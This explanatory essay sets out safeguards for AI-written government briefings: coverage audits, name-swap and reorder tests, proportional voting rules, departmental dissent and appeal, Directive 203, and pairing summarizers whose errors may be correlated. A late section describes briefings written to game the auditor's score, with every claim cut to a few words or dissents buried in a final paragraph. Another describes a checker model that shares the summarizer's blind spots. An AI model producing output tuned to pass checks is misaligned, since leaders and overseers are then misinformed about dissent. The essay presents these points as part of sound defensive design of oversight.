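A simulation supports recording the position. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) modelled online polls in which each voter sees only a few of the submitted arguments, and compared a published rule for choosing those arguments with random choice. When every submission gave real reasons, voters saw about the same share of the reasons under both methods. The rule did clearly better when the comparison also measured how early each reason appeared. The voters were software agents, so the result is better evidence about the measures than about people.

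A coverage audit also misses framing, and it can't recover a claim that a department left out of its own paper. Checking 20 claims would take under eight minutes at the 23 seconds per response that British officials took with Consult, though a careful reader would need longer.

Software can do a cruder version of this check with almost no effort by counting how many of the names in the papers reappear in the briefing. But the name count that Huang and colleagues used leaves out dates and numbers, and the Energy Department's case on the aluminum tubes depended partly on numbers.

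### Shuffling the papers and swapping the names

In a perturbation test, the operator changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the lead judgment, the main conclusion at the top of the briefing, changes too. He can reorder the papers, replace the departments' names with neutral labels, or swap two names throughout.

Four papers can go in 24 orders, but four runs are enough to put each paper first once. The operator also needs several unchanged runs, because a summarizer can produce different briefings from identical papers. Suppose it leads with Defense's view in 15 of 20 unchanged runs, but in only 7 of 20 after the operator swaps the names of Defense and State. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A fall from 12 to 10 would be little evidence that the names matter. But a summarizer that changes its lead judgment in 8 of 20 runs on the same papers has a problem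 whatever the names are.

Operators have reason to test whether names in particular affect the summaries. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models summarized the same passage differently after researchers replaced one political figure with another. In their own tests, order made no significant difference, but the articles were short, so an operator with six long assessments should still test for order effects.

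Swapping names is harder with policy papers than with news. A paper that discusses armoured divisions and base construction will look like Defense's work whatever name is at the top. And sometimes the name should matter. The Energy Department knew more about centrifuges than the other agencies did, so a summarizer could have been right to give its view of the tubes extra weight. A change in the lead judgment after a swap is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the summarizer is unfair.

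These tests can't detect a bias unrelated to names or order. A summarizer that always drops the least confident paper will pass, because it drops that paper in every position and under every name. The tests take little work, since the operator can run them overnight and has to read only the opening sentences. But he has to repeat them whenever the vendor updates the model or somebody edits the instruction.

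### A rule for dividing the page

The operator could also adopt a rule for choosing which points go into the briefing. Voting theorists have studied a similar problem, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and a fixed number of candidates win seats. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard for the outcome, called justified representation. With *n* voters and *k* seats, if at least *n*/*k* voters all approve of the same candidate, then at least one of those voters must have approved of a winner.

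For a briefing, the voters can be analysts and the seats can be the points it has room for. With 20 analysts and 5 points, the threshold is 20/5, or 4. If four analysts all want the leader to know that a key source is unreliable, at least one of them must be represented in the briefing. A lone dissenter or a group of two or three has no such protection.

Choosing the most popular points can fail this test. Suppose the 20 analysts fall into groups of 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and each group approves only its own points. If the group of six has five points, each gets six approvals, more than any other group's points. The largest group would then fill the whole briefing, even though it includes less than a third of the analysts.

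A better procedure is to choose the point with the most approvals, set aside everyone who approved it, and repeat with the remaining analysts. In the example, the five places go to the five largest groups, and only the lone analyst is left out. If four analysts share a point, this procedure can never leave out all four. If all four remained at the end, each of the five chosen points must have been approved by at least four of the analysts remaining when it was chosen. Those approvals would account for all 20 analysts, so nobody could remain.

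The standard is still quite weak. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a summary with room for seven opinions. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the standard, so the other five could be anything. A stricter version requires every chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people, but they can still repeat one another.

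A more serious weakness for a custodian is that an analyst counts as represented if the briefing includes anything she approved. INR did not dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a briefing that included that claim but left out INR's dissent on the nuclear programme could have passed. The operator can reduce this problem by holding the vote only on points the agencies dispute.

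It also matters who counts as a voter. If each of four agencies has one vote and the briefing has five points, the threshold falls below one vote, so even an agency that stands alone is guaranteed a point. This would protect a lone dissent much better than counting analysts would. But it would also give an agency with no expertise the same right to a point as the Energy Department, and one official complained about this kind of equal treatment in the Iraq estimate.

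### Auditing real deliberations

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) used justified representation to audit 12 past sessions from three public deliberations on American elections and on AI. Participants had proposed questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator had chosen 7 to 11 of them. Nobody had recorded which questions each participant would have approved, so the researchers estimated this from how closely each question resembled the participant's own. They then looked for the largest group whose members would all have been better served by the same unasked question.

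The moderators' choices failed the standard in six of the 12 sessions. In the worst case, one unasked question would have served about 60 of the 293 participants better, even though a group of 27 was large enough to deserve a place. These human moderators had no obvious stake in the outcome, which suggests that neutrality alone does not make a selection representative.

The researchers also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write 100 sets of questions for each session, shuffling the participants' questions each time. The average GPT-4o set was more representative than the moderator's in ten of the 12 sessions and failed the standard in three. These results are slightly less favourable than De and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithmic methods consistently beat the moderators. The best of the 100 sets met the standard in all 12 sessions. An operator could do the same by generating many briefings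 and keeping the one that scores best, as long as the score measures what the leader needs.

A program that chose only from the participants' own questions, and optimized for the same measure, did at least as well as the best GPT-4o set in nine of the 12 sessions. This suggests that the own-words rule need not make a briefing less representative, although copying sentences from the departments' papers does make it less fluent.

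The audit takes little computing time, and the researchers have built it into a platform that has hosted deliberations in more than 50 countries. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the same standard to online comments, so that every large enough group with a shared preference gets a comment near the top.

Estimating approval from similar wording is riskier for intelligence than for questions to a panel. "The tubes are for centrifuges" and "the tubes are not for centrifuges" share a subject and nearly all their words, so software might assume that an agency that wrote one would approve the other. With only a few departments, the operator can avoid the problem by asking each one which points it approves.

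Syed and colleagues would restrict the language model further. It could label the reasons in each submission, and the submission's author could see and correct the labels. A published rule would then make the selection by counting endorsements and the links people have made between arguments, without interpreting any text. Anyone could rerun the rule and get the same result, so people who object to a selection could check the inputs or debate the rule.

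In the simulation, selections made under this restriction covered only three or four percentage points less of the available reasons than the best possible selection would have. The scheme also lets each voter, rather than the operator, adjust the rule's weights. In a briefing, this would shift some influence from the chief of staff back to the leader.

Some writers accept that AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine can find common ground, but argue that nobody should use one in a binding vote if its reasoning can't be reconstructed, just as nobody should accept a vote count that can't be audited, however accurate it is. The comparison is weaker for a briefing because the leader can question the departments before she decides, though it becomes stronger if she rarely does.

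### Review, dissent and appeal

The departments can do much of the checking. The custodian sends each one the draft briefing with a short deadline. A department may correct the account of its own position and attach a dissent in its own words, as Cutler's Planning Board allowed. If the custodian refuses a correction, the department may appeal to the leader.

Eisenhower's system had two further safeguards that would still be useful. Cutler wanted "an unbreakable engagement", as Burke quotes him, that Planning Board members would brief their own chiefs before each Council meeting. The Secretary of State would then arrive knowing what the paper contained and what it lacked. After the meeting, usually within a few days, the staff circulated a written record of what the president had decided, and departments could object to it. These objections, which officials called "reclammas", could keep errors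 in the record from misleading the people who had to carry out the decision.

Departmental review can catch problems that are hard to measure. Someone checking a summary against a list of claims might accept a vague paraphrase of State's position on Korea, but State's own representative would see at once that the paraphrase left out State's main condition.

But each department reads mainly for its own interests, so nobody is likely to complain that the briefing omits an option no department supports, or that two departments relied on the same informant. Review also depends on people being willing to object, and Curlee argues that intelligence officers have learned from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet.

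The largest drawback is time, but the departments may also start to negotiate. If State can hold up the briefing until Defense softens a sentence, the briefing may become the kind of compromise the own-words rule was supposed to prevent. The custodian can limit this by letting each department change only the account of its own position. Limiting appeals, for example to one point per department, would keep the leader from receiving all the original arguments again as complaints.

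### What Directive 203 requires

American intelligence agencies already have written rules that address part of this problem. According to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*, Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis, and the office issued its first standards in 2007. The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the director reapproved in June 2023.

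The directive applies to all analytic products of the intelligence agencies. It states that significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read the products. Products must also acknowledge significant contrary information, but they must put a clear main message up front. An AI summarizer that followed all three instructions would probably open with the majority view and put the dissent further down.

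The directive also assigns probability ranges to common hedges. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for instance, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Software could easily compare these terms in an agency's paper and in the briefing, and flag any judgment that had moved from one range to another. It wouldn't detect the loss of a phrase such as "we judge", which has no assigned range.

Each agency must review its own products against the standards, and ODNI runs a wider programme of reviews and reports its findings to Congress. An analyst who thinks a product is biased complains first within her own agency. If that fails, or if she doubts that the agency will keep her complaint confidential, she can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds. The ombuds can arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry. The directive does not authorize the ombuds to stop a briefing from reaching the president or give a dissenting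 agency the right to appeal to the president.

The directive does not mention AI. An AI-written briefing issued by the CIA would still have to meet the directive's standards, but one that White House staff generated from State and Defense policy papers probably would not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505, dated January 2025. Practice still seems unsettled. In 2026 The Cipher Brief listed questions facing the CIA, including how analysts should validate AI-assisted analysis and distinguish an AI system's synthesis from a person's judgment.

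### Using more than one summarizer

Leaders have long protected themselves from a bad adviser by asking a second one. An operator can likewise give the same papers to two AI systems and compare the briefings. If a dissent appears in only one briefing, someone checks the papers.

How well this works depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each omits a given dissent 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both omit it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure rises by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6 percentage points, to 13.6%.

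| What happens to the dissent | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both briefings keep it | 64% | 73.6% |
| Only one keeps it | 32% | 12.8% |
| Both drop it | 4% | 13.6% |

The comparison can mislead the operator because he sees only whether the two briefings match. When the errors are correlated, the briefings differ on about an eighth of the dissents instead of a third. They look more reliable, although more than three times as many dissents are missing from both.

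Adding more models may not help much. Errors could correlate at 0.6 if, for example, all the models treated 60% of dissents identically because their training was similar, and made independent mistakes on the rest. They would then all drop 20% of that 60%, so the same 12% of all dissents would be missing from every briefing, however many models the operator used. A third model would reduce the joint failure rate only from 13.6% to about 12.3%.

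These correlations are assumptions, and the available studies provide only indirect evidence about the real ones. All the models that Huang and colleagues tested gave the centre too little space, so a second model would probably not have restored what the first left out. But some leaned right and others left, so comparing summaries from one of each might have revealed their slants. The models that Aghaebe and colleagues tested on film reviews also differed greatly in how clearly they reported disagreement. Models therefore seem to share some errors but not others.

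Neither study measured how often two models drop the same dissent, but an operator could do so by inserting 100 known dissents into old papers, running both systems and counting the losses. If each system lost 20 and the same 13 or 14 were missing from both, the correlation between their losses would be about 0.6. The extra computing costs little. Most of the expense is in resolving the differences between the two briefings, which should be a person's job, because if an AI system merged them, the leader would again depend on a single system's choice of what to include.

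### A checker that shares the summarizer's weaknesses

Operators will want to automate these checks, and the obvious tool is a language model. But if the same model writes and audits the summary, it may fail to recognize a caveat as important both times. It would then leave the caveat out of the summary and off the audit's list of claims, and the audit would report full coverage. In tests by Huang and colleagues, for instance, the largest Gemma model was a poor judge of summaries written by its own model family.

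Using different software only partly solves the problem. De and colleagues scored their most representative selections again with two other similarity models and got consistently good results, which shows that the three models' scores are consistent but not that they are correct. The researchers also tested the models on pairs of questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. Each model rated a true duplicate as more similar than a non-duplicate about 87% of the time. That is accurate enough to flag possible omissions for a person to check, but the models could easily misjudge a lone dissent.

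A better safeguard is to test the checker with planted errors. The operator deletes ten claims from a sound briefing and counts how many the checker reports missing. If it reports six, everyone knows roughly how far to trust it.

The coverage audit still works despite this objection if the agencies write the lists of claims and a person does the marking. The proportional rule also works as long as the agencies state their own approvals, because the rest is arithmetic. Perturbation tests work if a person reads the lead judgments. A second summarizer from the same developer probably doesn't add much protection. The objection affects review by the departments least, because State knows what it meant without asking a model.

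### Briefings written to pass

An operator who knows how the auditor will score a briefing can tell the summarizer to aim for a high score. The summarizer might then include all 20 claims in five words each, without their conditions, or put every dissent in a dense final paragraph. Such a briefing would score very well on coverage but leave the leader no better informed.

Departments can exploit the rules too. If a department splits one objection into five claims, it will appear to have lost five claims when the briefing drops that objection. In the simulation by Syed and colleagues, the share of the available reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34% when a coalition flooded the poll with submissions that all gave the same reasons. When the rule was adjusted for the number of authors, the share still fell to 44%. A cap on the number of claims per department would be a simpler defence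 when there are only a few departments.

Coverage audits can be gamed unless the auditor also records where each claim appears and whether its wording was weakened. They are harder to game if the operator doesn't see the claim lists until the briefing is finished. The proportional rule is easier to exploit, because one bland point that every agency approves can satisfy it. A second summarizer helps only if its operator has not given it the same instruction as the first. Perturbation tests are more reliable, because the surest way to make a summarizer pass them is to make it ignore names and order, which is the purpose of the tests. Departmental review is the hardest to game, since a representative who wants the leader to understand her argument will not accept a five-word mention just because it counts as coverage.

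### Disagreements about which claims matter

In the example of the four departments, Energy's coverage was zero. The summarizer was right to drop Energy's two claims if they concerned a minor change to a pipeline survey, but the briefing was useless if one of them was that the weapons would not work. The percentages are the same in both cases, and the departments will disagree about which claims are important.

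Before the summarizer runs, each department could name the two or three claims it would not want the leader to decide without. A briefing would pass the audit only if it included all of them. This is more practical than using weights, which don't solve the problem because whoever sets them decides much of the result. Departments will sometimes choose badly or strategically, but the choice is theirs, and the limit makes them set priorities.

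Coverage audits are still useful in that reduced form. The proportional rule has the same weakness at an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide which points the analysts vote on. Perturbation tests don't depend on a list of claims. Comparing two summarizers can reveal a difference that nobody had identified as important beforehand, though somebody must then judge whether it matters. An attached dissent avoids the dispute most directly, because the department uses its hundred words for whatever it considers most important.

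### When there is no time

In a crisis, the papers may arrive only an hour before the president's meeting. Coordination between agencies can take hours or days, so there would be no time for a full round of drafts, corrections and appeals, or for a ballot of 20 analysts.

The operator can still run perturbation tests and planted-dissent tests months ahead, on old papers of similar length. The operator can also run two summarizers at once and have software list the differences between their summaries in minutes, though a person needs time to review them. If each department has marked its essential claims, an official can check a one-page summary against them before the meeting.

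Attaching dissents takes even less time. A department can write its hundred words at the top of its own paper, and ordinary software can copy them under the briefing without any model rewriting them. Skipping this check would be the hardest to justify. Departments can also keep a limited right to appeal if their representatives may tell the president at the start of the meeting what the briefing got wrong.

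The full coverage audit can wait until the following week. By then it is too late to change the decision, but the operator can still correct the summarizer before the next crisis, and a department whose main claim was left out of the summary can prove it.
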